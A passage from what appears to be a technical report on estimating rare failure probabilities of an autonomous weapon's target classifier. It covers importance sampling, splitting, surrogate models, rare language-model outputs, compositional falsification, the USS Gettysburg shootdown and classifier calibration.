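The average contribution is 5.0 per 100,000, already the right order of magnitude. The integral in the variance formula is 5.53 × 10⁻⁹ and P² is 1.00 × 10⁻⁹, so the variance of a single run is about 4.5 times P². Reducing the error to 10 per cent takes about 450 runs, about 7,000 times fewer than plain sampling needs.

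The best possible proposal is f(x)p(x)/P, the operational distribution restricted to failures. Every draw from it is a failure with weight P, so one run would give the right answer, as Renganathan and Booth prove. Building it requires already knowing P and the whole failure region, but most of the methods below are attempts to approximate it.

### A failure region that the margin hides

Suppose the weapon also fires when x falls below −3.9, because of a fault outside the classifier. The margin, 4 − x, is above 7.9 there, compared with 4 when there is no disturbance, so the weapon appears safest by this measure where the fault occurs. The true failure probability rises to 7.98 in 100,000.

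With the proposal centred on 4, about one draw in 700 trillion falls below −3.9. A test of 450 runs would give an estimate of about 3.17 in 100,000 with an apparent error of 10 per cent, and a test of 10,000 runs would give much the same figure with an apparent error of 2 per cent. Both estimates would be about 60 per cent too low. The estimator is correct on average only because that one draw in 700 trillion would have a weight of 18 billion or more.

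The usual remedy is to keep some draws from the original distribution. If testers take 90 per cent of their draws from the proposal centred on 4 and 10 per cent from the operational distribution, q is never less than a tenth of p, so no weight exceeds 10. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) use such a mixture in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. They give the general rule that if a share α of the draws comes from the surrogate's distribution, no weight exceeds 1/(1 − α).

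The cap removes the extreme weights, but it does not ensure that testers find the hidden region. Only the 10 per cent of runs that are ordinary draws can reach it, so a test hits it about once in 208,000 runs. A test of 10,000 runs has a 95 per cent chance of missing the region and reporting a failure rate of about 3.2 in 100,000. If one run hits it, that run's weight of about 10 pushes the estimate above 100 in 100,000, about 13 times the true rate.

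The table gives the number of runs needed for a true relative error of 10 per cent:

| Where the draws come from | If failures occur only above 4 | If they also occur below −3.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Operational distribution | 3.2 million | 1.25 million |
| Normal centred on 4 | 450 | 75 quadrillion |
| 90% centred on 4, 10% operational | 510 | 7.6 million |
| Half centred on 4, half on −3.9 | 1,000 | 470 |

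When the surrogate has found every failure region, the mixture needs only about 60 extra runs. When it has missed one, the mixture needs six times as many runs as plain sampling. The last row shows that the hidden region isn't hard to measure once testers know it exists. The difficulty is finding it, which is a search problem that reweighting doesn't solve.

### Cross-entropy and multilevel splitting

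The cross-entropy method finds a proposal by repeated refitting. Testers draw runs from the current distribution, rank them by a score, and refit the distribution to the best tenth, using the weights so that the fit reflects how likely each run is in use. With the margin as the score and enough draws to smooth out chance, the method would move through the toy example like this:

| Round | Draws centred on | Best tenth lie above | New centre |
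|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4, the failure threshold | 4.23 |

In the third round, about a quarter of the draws fail, so the method stops raising the threshold and fits the final distribution to the failures. With 1,000 runs per round and 450 for the final estimate, the method uses about 3,450 runs in total.

A round of 1,000 draws has a 3 per cent chance of containing a failure. In the other 97 per cent of cases, a yes-or-no score is the same for every run, so the refitted distribution stays roughly where it was. Moss and colleagues make the same point about methods that need a real-valued output with a failure threshold. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues left cross-entropy out of their comparisons for this reason. One of their systems failed once in 110,000 runs, and they judged that fitting a good proposal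 distribution directly would take far more than 300,000 runs.

Multilevel splitting breaks the rare event into a sequence of more common ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes the adaptive version. It starts with a population of draws from the operational distribution and sets the first level at a score that a chosen share of them reaches. It discards the draws below that level and copies the survivors to refill the population. It then moves each copy by small random steps, rejecting any that fall below the level and accepting or rejecting the others so that the population still follows the operational distribution above it. The method repeats this process until the level reaches the failure threshold. The estimate is the product of the shares that survived.

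In the toy example, the levels x = 1.28, 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72 each keep a tenth of the remaining population. About 32 per cent of the last group exceeds 4, so the probability of exceeding 4 is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.317, or 3.17 in 100,000. The levels split an event with a probability of one in 31,600 into five events that each have a probability of one in ten or better.

A yes-or-no score has no levels between "safe" and failure, so splitting with it is just plain sampling. But splitting can use coarse steps. In the earlier version of the toy example, the weapon changed mode at x = 2 and x = 3, and testers could use those changes as levels even if they had no margin.

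When the margin is used as the score, both methods keep the draws with the lowest margins. In the toy example, those draws all have x above 1.28 after the first round, so neither method would find the failures where x is below −3.9.

### Learning from weaker versions of the system

Uesato and colleagues get their guidance from weaker versions of a reinforcement-learning agent, which fail more often, because the final agent would fail far too rarely to learn from. The agent passes through many of these versions as it trains, and each training run records the starting conditions and whether the agent failed. A neural network trained on these records predicts the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training.

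The method then uses the predictor to build the proposal. Testers can set the starting conditions but not the randomness inside each run, so the same conditions may fail on one run and pass on the next. In that case, the proposal with the lowest variance is proportional to the operational distribution multiplied by the square root of the failure probability. Relative to how often they occur in operation, conditions that fail one time in 100 are sampled a tenth as often as conditions that always fail. To sample from this proposal, the method draws conditions from the operational distribution and keeps each draw with a probability equal to the square root of the predicted failure probability. It simulates only the draws it keeps, so it can reject thousands of easy scenarios with almost no computation. Multiplying every prediction by the same number leaves the proposal unchanged, so only the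 relative sizes of the predictions matter.

They tested this on a simulated racing car and a simulated humanoid. The car failed if it hit a wall, and its starting condition was the shape of the track. The humanoid had to stay standing from a random starting pose. The search figures are medians over five agents. The estimation figures are the number of runs needed for a 95 per cent chance that the estimate is within a factor of three of the true probability.

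| Task | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, plain sampling | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Estimate the probability, plain sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimate the probability, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, the predictor let testers find a failure with about 3,100 times fewer runs, but estimate the probability of failure with only 34 times fewer. The gain is smaller for estimation because an estimate has to account for all the failures, whereas a search can stop at the easiest one. Uesato and colleagues argue that their estimates must cover the failures well, because the variance would be very large if the predictor had neglected some. But the toy example shows that the variance testers observe can stay small even when a region of failures is missing. The comparison with plain sampling, which used 5 million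 driving runs and 20 million humanoid runs, is better evidence for their estimates. At five minutes per run, 20 million weapon simulations would take about 190 years on one machine.

The estimates also helped to choose between versions. Of 50 humanoid agents saved at different points in training, 36 never failed under plain sampling, so that method couldn't rank those 36. Using the predictor quickly revealed the weaker ones and led to an agent more than three times as reliable. This would help a military decide whether a software update is safer than the version it replaces.

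This approach assumes that the weaker versions fail in related ways. Early versions of a weapon's classifier probably misclassify the same hazy or head-on views of an airliner as the final version, but testing them would not reveal a timing fault introduced when engineers connected the finished classifier to the launcher. Testers also need the old versions, so a buyer would have to ask the supplier to keep them. If none exist, a deliberately weakened version may work instead. Parulekar and Liu describe work in which researchers alter a language model's internal activations so that it produces harmful answers more often, then reweight those answers to estimate how often the original model would give them.

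### Fitting a model to passes and failures

Moss and colleagues work directly from yes-or-no outcomes. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result at an untried input from the results nearby and reports more uncertainty where it has fewer of them. A logistic function turns its output into a probability of failure. Each round then adds three runs:

- one where the model is most uncertain, with a preference for likely conditions;
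- one near the predicted boundary between passing and failing;
- one inside the predicted failure region, drawn in proportion to the operational distribution.

An artificial problem with two separate failure regions, one less likely than the other, shows what each kind of run contributes. Every version had 90 runs, and the figures are from five repetitions:

| How the method chose its runs | Share of runs that failed | Relative error of the estimate |
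|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Boundary only | 41.1% | 93.7% |
| Predicted failures only | 70.7% | 21.7% |
| All three | 29.8% | 3.6% |

Testing only on the boundary produced failures in two runs out of five but an almost worthless estimate of their probability. The estimate was probably poor because the runs clustered around one region. Exploring by uncertainty found few failures but estimated their probability almost as well as the full method did. A high rate of failures in testing therefore doesn't mean the estimate is good.

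The method also compared well with plain sampling, which produced no failures in 252,500 runs on one test problem. The Gaussian process converged in under 1,000 runs on all three test problems. On a decision-making task with random outcomes, where the failure probability was about 4.1 in 10,000, it found failures in about 9 per cent of its runs.

The main application was a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing approaches. The flight simulator X-Plane generated the images, and the method varied the glide angle and the distance to the runway. It found 571 missed detections in 999 runs and estimated a failure probability of 0.58 per cent. Plain sampling would have found about 6 failures in the same number of runs. The work supplements the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft, so regulators already see estimates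 of this kind. But the test varied only two conditions, the detector's failure rate was moderate, and there is no independent figure for its true failure probability. A weapon test might vary a dozen conditions, and the time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs.

The final step also has a problem. When the system always gives the same result for the same input, Moss and colleagues calculate the failure probability from the model's predictions over a grid of 250,000 points, weighted by the operational distribution. This requires no further simulation, but the weights correct only for how likely each point is. If the model predicts "safe" in a region where the weapon fires, the estimate omits that region's entire probability.

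### Surrogate-guided estimators from 2026

Renganathan and Booth correct for this error by taking the failure probability according to the surrogate, which they can calculate from millions of predictions, and adding the weighted average difference between the true and predicted outcomes in the real simulations. When a real run fails where the surrogate predicted "safe", this difference adds the missing probability back.

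Testers who adopt the method should set aside fresh runs for calculating the correction, separate from those used to train the surrogate. Renganathan and Booth use the same runs for training and correction, and their Gaussian process formulas have no noise term, so the surrogate reproduces its training results exactly. A correction calculated from those runs would be close to zero however wrong the surrogate was elsewhere.

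The rest of the method builds the proposal. The surrogate gives each input a probability of failure, and the method fits a smooth distribution to likely inputs with a high probability of failing. It mixes in draws from the operational distribution, starting at 30 per cent and falling slowly towards zero. The results are impressive:

| Problem | Inputs | True failure probability | Runs until the estimate was accurate |
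|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial function, four failure regions | 2 | 9.1 in 100,000 | About 200 |
| Loaded beam | 4 | 35 in 100,000 | About 75 |
| Rotating shaft | 5 | 0.47 in 100,000 | Under 100 |

In the artificial problem, the five starting runs missed three of the four failure regions, and the method had found all four by run 45. Renganathan and Booth say that the method won't miss any region, because it never stops drawing from the operational distribution. But this is guaranteed only as the number of runs goes to infinity. If draws from the operational distribution make up a fixed 10 per cent of runs, one run in 208,000 lands in the toy example's hidden region, and a shrinking share would make such runs rarer.

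All of these problems also have a continuous score that changes smoothly as failure approaches, such as how far the beam bends, so the surrogate can predict a failure region from runs that came close to it. Renganathan and Booth warn that abrupt changes may slow the method down, and that it has no natural way to handle choices from a list, such as aircraft type.

The method in *Integration of Local and Global Surrogates for Failure Probability Estimation* (Gaymann, Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) also depends on a continuous score. It extends an earlier method that uses the surrogate's prediction wherever the predicted score is far from the failure threshold and runs the real simulator only in a buffer zone around the threshold. The new method fits extra local surrogates inside the zone to reduce the number of simulations. This concentrates effort where a small prediction error would change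 the verdict. If the score were the classifier margin, however, the failures below x = −3.9 would have margins of at least 7.9 and lie far outside any reasonable buffer. Gaymann and colleagues caution that a surrogate built from poorly placed runs can bias the estimate.

Dietrich and colleagues need only a yes-or-no outcome. They fit a Gaussian process to passes and failures, draw a simple shape around the predicted failures, and take a share α of their runs from inside it and the rest from the operational distribution. They then calculate an upper limit on the failure probability instead of a single estimate. For N runs and a chance β of being wrong, the limit is

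average + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

where "average" is the weighted average of the outcomes, V is its variance per run, and W is the cap on the weights. The limit is valid even when the surrogate has missed a failure region, because the last term allows for rare, heavily weighted failures that testers haven't seen.

That allowance is large. In the toy example with both failure regions, 10,000 runs and a weight cap of 10, a test that missed the hidden region would give a limit of about 860 in 100,000 at 95 per cent confidence, more than 100 times the true probability. Plain sampling with no failures in 10,000 runs gives a limit of 30 in 100,000 at the same confidence. The surrogate therefore weakens the guarantee even though it makes the estimate look better, at least until the number of runs is much larger.

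With enough runs, the method gives a limit closer to the true value than plain sampling does. In a simulated braking scenario with a failure probability of 0.845 per cent, its limit approached the true value faster. On a simulated four-rotor drone with 12 state variables, the surrogate missed some failures, and Dietrich and colleagues took only 15 per cent of their runs from it. After a million runs the limit was 1.38 per cent, compared with 1.43 per cent for plain sampling and a true value of about 1.37 per cent. Both failures are common compared with a weapon firing on an airliner.

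### Rare outputs of language models

Estimates of very small probabilities are hard to check, because checking one requires the heavy sampling that the estimate was meant to avoid. Small language models are an exception, since they run fast enough for billions of trials. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often a model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) would be a particular one when the input was random text of a given kind. This happens when that token's logit exceeds all the others, just as a misclassification happens when a wrong class has the highest logit.

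The researchers tested the estimation methods on models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of input, such as Python code and Spanish text. For each combination, they measured the true probabilities with 2³² samples, about 4.3 billion, and picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was then limited to 65,536 model calls, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

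Two methods used importance sampling. One made input tokens more common if they tended to raise the target's logit, treating each position separately. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk, which let it find combinations of tokens that work together. This second method did better on the larger models, where such interactions probably matter more. A third method, quadratic logit decomposition, turned 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones without searching for failures. It split the model's internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombined them as if they were independent.

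The simplest method, which a weapon tester might try first, fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit on ordinary inputs, then uses the curve to estimate how often the gap would reach zero. It did barely better than giving every token the same well-chosen guess. Quadratic logit decomposition did better than the normal curve, and both importance-sampling methods did better still. A classifier margin recorded in safe runs is therefore weak evidence about how often the margin will reach zero.

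The ranking of the better methods is less certain. Many of the estimates were exactly zero, which the scoring formula couldn't handle, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's output with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They reran the benchmark with a score that accepts zeros and found that the importance-sampling estimates for the rarest tokens were often zero, because the search never found an input that produced them.

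The paper's own method applies multilevel splitting to the model's activations, with the target's logit margin as the score. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it beat the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did better because its estimates tend to be too high. For a weapon, underestimating the chance of an attack on an airliner is surely the worse mistake, so testers may reasonably prefer quadratic logit decomposition even though it is less accurate.

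Splitting benefited here from a margin that passes zero exactly when the target token appears, so no failure could occur at a margin that looked safe. A weapon test would lack this advantage. Splitting still produced some severe underestimates, most visibly on hexadecimal text, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to a poor fit between the real activations and the distribution they sampled from.

Forecasting is another option when no failure has appeared. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave each test query an elicitation probability, the chance that the model produces a harmful output when it answers that query repeatedly. This probability is a graded number even if the output never appears. They then extrapolated from the highest values to the queries a model will receive in use, and could predict how often those queries would exceed a danger threshold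 that no test query had reached. The forecasts depended heavily on the choice of curve. A log-normal curve slightly underestimated the most extreme values and therefore greatly underestimated how often dangerous queries would occur.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses similar estimates to calculate the chance of meeting at least one dangerous query. If one query in 10,000 is above the threshold, the chance that at least one of 5,000 queries will be is 1 − 0.9999^5000, or about 39 per cent. The same calculation would apply to a weapon's encounters with civilian aircraft, if testers could measure a failure probability for each kind of encounter. Nearly all of those measurements would be zero if the software were sealed and reported only whether it fired. Testers could extrapolate from margins instead, but they could then forecast only failures preceded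 by low margins. In the toy example, a thousand ordinary runs would give a good forecast of the failures above 4 but no indication of those below −3.9.

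## Whether to search for the misclassification or for the engagement

A tester can search for images that make the classifier label an airliner as a bomber, or for simulated runs in which the weapon fires on the airliner. Even with the same optimiser, the two searches may find different failures, because the weapon can hold fire despite a wrong label, or fire on the airliner because of an error elsewhere in the system.

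Testing the classifier alone is much faster than simulating full engagements. If an engagement takes five minutes to simulate and the classifier handles 100 images a second, it can score 30,000 images in that time. Every image yields a classifier margin, so the search has a slope to follow from the start. Any error found is in the classifier, so the supplier knows which part to fix. The supplier can also run the test before the tracker and launcher software exist. And if the weapon fires only at objects its classifier has labelled hostile, it cannot attack an airliner without at least one wrong label.

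The argument for testing the whole system is that most wrong labels may not lead to a wrong engagement. A tracker may discard a brief wrong label, or the mislabelled airliner may be out of range. A search that tests only the classifier counts both errors as successes and may use all its runs finding others like them. It also cannot find faults in the tracker, the data links or the abort procedure. In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi and colleagues object that methods for attacking classifiers mostly ignore the surrounding system, and they want the search to use the whole system's requirement. The drawback of running the whole system is that the result may show only whether the weapon fired.

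### Three wrong frames in a row

The weapon described earlier acts only after three hostile frames in a row. If its classifier mislabels an airliner in 1 per cent of frames and the errors are independent, the chance that any three given frames are all wrong is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

If the error rate stays at 1 per cent but the frame after a wrong one is also wrong 90 per cent of the time, the chance of three wrong frames in a row becomes 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81 per cent, which is 8,100 times higher than with independent errors. Over a ten-second encounter at 30 frames a second, the chance of at least one such run is about 0.03 per cent with independent errors and about 22 per cent with persistent ones.

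The 90 per cent figure is an assumption, but some persistence seems likely. Haze, viewing angle and paint scheme hardly change in a thirtieth of a second, so whatever caused the misclassification in one frame is usually still there in the next. Random sensor noise, however, can change with every frame.

An objective built on single frames cannot distinguish these cases and may rank the less dangerous one higher. Suppose sensor noise raises the error rate to 3 per cent but leaves the errors independent, while haze keeps the rate at 1 per cent but makes the errors persist. A search for the highest error rate would select the noise. Yet three given frames are all wrong 0.0027 per cent of the time in the noise and 0.81 per cent of the time in the haze, so this failure is 300 times as likely in the haze.

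A test set of unrelated photographs, however large, has the same weakness because it contains no consecutive frames. Testers need short sequences and a record of how long each error lasts as well as how often errors occur. They could get both by running a few seconds of rendered video through the classifier and tracker together, without simulating the whole engagement.

### From error rates to the chance of meeting a requirement

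Testers can still learn something about the whole system from classifier results if they also model what the system does with each label. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) starts from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each label to objects of each true class. In the paper's invented example, a car approaches a sidewalk that may hold a pedestrian, another object or nothing. In 15 cases where a pedestrian is there, the classifier reports a pedestrian 10 times, another object twice and an empty sidewalk three times.

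The car must stop just before the sidewalk if there is a pedestrian, and must not stop there otherwise. It can change its speed by only one unit per step. At each step the controller receives a label and plans a stop for "pedestrian", slows to a crawl for "object", or speeds up for "empty". The car's current position and speed, together with the label, therefore determine its next position and speed, and the matrix gives the probability of each label. The chance of moving to a given next state is the sum of the probabilities of all labels that lead to it.

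The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates how likely the chain is to meet the temporal requirement, without running simulations. Existing model checkers can handle chains with billions of states.

One case is simple enough to work out by hand. A car that starts at the top speed of 10 has to slow down at every step to stop in time. It needs nine labels that are either "pedestrian" or "object", since both slow it down, and then "pedestrian" at the last step. The chance is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 0.089. (The paper prints 0.895, which is a slip.)

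Multiplying the steps in this way assumes, as in the three-frame example, that each label is independent of the earlier ones. This assumption can err in either direction. If the first label lasted for the car's whole approach, the chance of stopping would be 10/15, or 67 per cent, so assuming independence makes the car look much worse than it is. For the weapon that needs three wrong frames, the same assumption makes the system look 8,100 times safer than it is.

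Testers could fix this by including the last label in the chain's state. They would then have to measure, on video, the probability of each label given the one before. With the 90 per cent figure, the chain would give the correct 0.81 per cent.

Badithela (2024), in *Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis at Caltech, applied the method to PointPillars, a network that detects objects in laser scans. On 6,019 scans from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, the detector correctly labelled 14,884 of 23,500 pedestrians, or 63 per cent. In the chapter on this work, *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, Badithela concedes that the resulting chances of meeting the requirement are far too low for the failure rates often expected of such systems, which range from one in a million to one in a billion. This is partly because the analysis leaves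 out tracking, which would let the car keep a record of a pedestrian whom the detector missed in one frame.

The chapter also has a version of the matrix that counts statements such as "there is a pedestrian" instead of the class of each object, because the car's response depends on whether there are pedestrians ahead, not how many. For a weapon, the useful statement would be "this is something the weapon may attack". But if "there is a pedestrian" covers everything at a given distance, detecting someone behind the car hides the failure to detect someone in front of it. Badithela therefore also divided each distance band into patches about as wide as a car, which gave results between those of the other two versions.

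The calculation can also run backwards, deriving the classifier's requirement from the system's. In a case study with the crosswalk one unit of distance away, the detector had to recognise about 95.7 per cent of pedestrians for the system to have the required 89.1 per cent chance of behaving correctly towards a pedestrian. This would give a weapon's classifier team a performance requirement based on what the whole system needs, although that requirement would still depend on the independence assumption. The guarantees also hold only for scenarios like those in the evaluation data, as Badithela notes in the thesis's *Concluding Remarks*.

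### Searching the classifier only where it matters

Compositional falsification keeps the cheap classifier search but uses the whole system to decide where to search and which errors count. Dreossi and colleagues developed it for the automatic braking system described earlier. It has five steps:

1. Replace the classifier with one that is always right, simulate the system across the range of scenes, and record which scenes meet the requirement.
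2. Do the same with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the scenes that pass with the perfect classifier and fail with the always-wrong one. Dreossi and colleagues call these the region of uncertainty.
4. Search the real classifier for errors, using only images that belong to this region.
5. Run the full system on each error to see whether it violates the requirement.

The first two steps don't need images, because the simulator supplies the label directly. In the braking experiment, this reduced the scene to two numbers, the car's starting speed and its distance from the obstacle. These steps also use only pass-or-fail results, but they can still find failures despite the plateau, because failures are common when the classifier is always wrong.

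An invented weapon that fires only within 8 kilometres shows how the results sort the scenes. Here "always wrong" should mean that the classifier labels every airliner hostile, since other wrong labels are harmless:

| Scene | Always-right classifier | Always-hostile classifier | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| The airliner stays 12 km away | Holds fire | Holds fire | Constant mislabelling does no harm, so skip the classifier search |
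| The airliner passes at 5 km | Holds fire | Fires | Search the classifier here |
| The tracker attaches an old hostile label to the airliner | Fires | Fires | The test has already found a failure outside the classifier |

A classifier-only search could never find the old label in the last row. The perfect classifier exposes it because no other possible cause of the failure remains.

The braking system used radar for obstacles within 30 metres and relied on a camera with an image classifier only beyond that. The requirement was that the car never hit a stationary car ahead. Dreossi and colleagues allowed starting speeds of up to 40 miles per hour and starting distances of up to 60 metres.

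To find errors in the classifier, a network called AlexNet, they described each picture by three numbers: the other car's position across the road, its distance, and the brightness. They tested 1,000 evenly spread combinations and interpolated between the results. The interpolation disagreed with AlexNet on 8.7 per cent of 300 random test pictures, but it directed the search to the middle of the road, where AlexNet tended to miss cars.

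They then ran the full system on misclassified pictures from the region of uncertainty. The robustness here is the smallest gap between the two cars:

| Starting speed (mph) | Starting distance (m) | Robustness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | −24.60 | Collision |
| 27 | 45 | −23.86 | Collision |
| 31 | 56 | −24.38 | Collision |
| 28 | 50 | 9.93 | Safe |
| 24 | 35 | 7.40 | Safe |
| 25 | 45 | 7.67 | Safe |

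The large negative values presumably arise because the model lets the car drive through the obstacle. AlexNet was wrong in all six cases, but only three led to a collision, and it would have been hard to guess which three. A car starting at 25 miles per hour from 40 metres crashed, while one starting 1 mile per hour slower and 5 metres closer did not.

In two of the collisions, Dreossi and colleagues moved the other car sideways to a position where they expected AlexNet to recognise it. Robustness rose from −23.86 to 9.09 in one case and from −24.38 to 12.41 in the other. Speed and distance had not changed, so the rise is good evidence that the classifier's error caused the crashes.

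A second network, Inception-v3, made an isolated error on a picture of a car less than 5 metres away. A margin search would have reported this error as a success. The error had no effect in the full system, because radar covered that distance and, even with perfect recognition, the approaching car crashed from there at any starting speed of 4 miles per hour or more.

The other experiment used a small network to detect cows on the road in a driving simulator. The network was 95 per cent accurate on its validation pictures. Dreossi and colleagues varied the cow's position, its rotation and the strength of the colour red, and found one cluster of errors and one isolated error. They report that most of the misclassified images led the car to hit the cow, but give no count. They did not use the perfect and always-wrong classifiers in this experiment, so the evidence for those steps comes from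 the first experiment alone. Neither experiment measures how many runs the method saves compared with an ordinary search.

For a weapon, the main risk is that the two extreme classifiers don't cover everything in between. Both give steady labels, whereas a real classifier can switch back and forth, as in the Uber crash. Changing labels could make a weapon's tracker lose an airliner and pick it up again under another target's identity. The weapon might then fire in a scene that the method had already discarded because it was safe with both extremes. A third set of runs with randomly switching labels would be a sensible addition. The region also becomes harder to map as the number of scene settings grows from two to a dozen.

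### The USS Gettysburg shootdown

On 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired missiles at two American F/A-18 fighters that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One fighter was hit after its crew had ejected, and the other missile passed just behind its target. The Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025. The incident is an unusually well-documented case of a military system engaging the wrong class of object, although it was not a failure of an autonomous weapon, because the ship's captain decided to fire.

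The crew misclassified the jets as anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement then attacking the carrier's strike group. A search that varied the jets' speed, height and heading might have found tracks that look like a missile's. But the investigation describes much more than the misclassification.

Much of the equipment that should have corrected the mistake was unreliable. The ship's Identification Friend or Foe system, which recognises friendly aircraft by their coded replies, failed intermittently, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. It showed out-of-date replies or failed to match them with other tracking data, and the sailors on watch did not know it was failing. Link 16, the data link that shares aircraft positions, had also dropped out repeatedly. The ship had kept its radar coverage reduced until shortly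 before the shooting so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead was also having problems.

Air Force Times reports that observers on the Gettysburg also wrongly believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and that the two jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly". The strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The ship launched its second missile about a minute after the first, so a prompt order might have protected the second jet.

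The Gettysburg had also operated with the strike group on only 7 of the previous 45 days, and TWZ reports that it took no part in planning that day's mission. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the lack of joint training among the causes, along with poor cohesion and the crew's failure to challenge a mistake forcefully enough. Even so, Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigators concluded sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), they put most of the blame on the captain and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent".

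A classifier-only search would have missed nearly all of this, because it changes what the sensor sees and leaves out everything that happens to the label afterwards. A full simulation of an autonomous weapon with similar inputs could vary the following:

| What went wrong | What a simulation could vary |
|---|---|
| Friend-or-foe replies were out of date | The age of the last valid reply |
| The watch did not know about the fault | The delay before the fault raises an alarm |
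| Link 16 dropped out | The length and timing of each outage |
| The crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed | The number of aircraft missing from the weapon's list of friendly flights |
| No cease-fire order came for almost five minutes | The time between the first warning and an abort order |

All of these vary by degree, so a search of the whole system would not have to rely on the final yes-or-no result. For example, it could lengthen a data-link outage until the weapon changed an aircraft's tag from "friendly" to "unknown", and then delay the abort order.

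The search should also vary the faults together. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 encounters, all three will fail together once in a million encounters only if their failures are independent. On the Gettysburg, the friend-or-foe system, the data link and the radar coverage all had trouble within hours of each other, while the crew was under attack. Testing each safeguard separately would miss such combinations, just as testing single frames misses errors that persist.

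Full simulation still covers only the faults that testers think to include. TWZ reports that the friend-or-foe problem also affected other ships, and that the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in the ships' combat system. A simulator built before the shooting might well have modeled the friend-or-foe system as working, and in that case no search objective would have found the failure.

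## Whether a falling objective means a failure is near

Whichever event testers search for, they usually guide the search with a surrogate measure, such as a margin or a count of mode changes. People who build search tools disagree about how far to trust these surrogates. Defenders point out that a bad surrogate can waste time but cannot make a test report a failure that didn't happen. They can also cite results from the ARCH-COMP competition, where 15,000 runs of uniform random search never made a car exceed its speed limit. Khandait and colleagues report that Part-X, a method guided by robustness, made the car exceed the limit in every trial, after about 31 runs on average.

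Critics answer that many tests end without finding a failure, and people then take this as evidence of safety. If the surrogate steered the search away from the failures, a dangerous weapon will look safe.

The two sides are mostly talking about different uses. A surrogate used to find one failure needs only to improve along some path from the search's starting point to a failure. It can be wrong almost everywhere else, and finding the failure shows that it was good enough. A surrogate used to estimate a probability must have low values around every failure region that adds much to the total. The results do not confirm that it does, and in the earlier toy example, missing one region made the estimate 60 per cent too low. Testers who conclude that a weapon is safe because a search found nothing rely on the same condition, although they may not notice.

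### Classifiers that are confident and wrong

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so it correctly labels 90 per cent of the images to which it gives 90 per cent confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that many networks were overconfident. For one network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, confidence and accuracy differed by 16.5 percentage points on average. Dividing all the logits by one well-chosen number, called the temperature, cut the gap to 1.3 points.

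This correction makes the confidences better calibrated but doesn't improve a search. With a temperature of 2, logit margins of 12, 9 and 6 become 6, 4.5 and 3. The runs keep the same order, so an optimiser that uses ranks will choose the same inputs as before, even if the margin wrongly ranks a dangerous scene as the safest.

Calibration is also an average over many images, so a classifier can be well calibrated overall and still be confidently wrong about one type of aircraft every time. For example, a classifier that is right on 99 per cent of 100,000 images makes 1,000 errors, and 200 of those could be every picture of one rare airliner.

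The problem is harder still with unfamiliar objects. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) used an evolutionary search to raise neural networks' confidence and produced patterns that mean nothing to a person. The networks labelled some of them as familiar objects with 99.99 per cent confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) later proved that a common kind of network becomes more and more confident as inputs move away from its training data in almost any direction. Far enough out, its logits change at constant rates, so the gap between the top two keeps growing.

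Suppose the airliner logit grows by 3 per unit of distance in some direction and the bomber logit by 2. At a distance of 10, "airliner" leads by 10 and its confidence is 99.995 per cent. In a slightly different direction the rates might be reversed, so that "bomber" leads by 10. A transport aircraft that was absent from the classifier's training data could therefore have a margin of 10 from one angle and −10 from another nearby. A search that scored only the first angle would rank the scene as very safe and move elsewhere. Testers can guard against this by also measuring each image's distance from the training images and giving those far away extra runs, whatever their margin.

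### Gradients that hide failures

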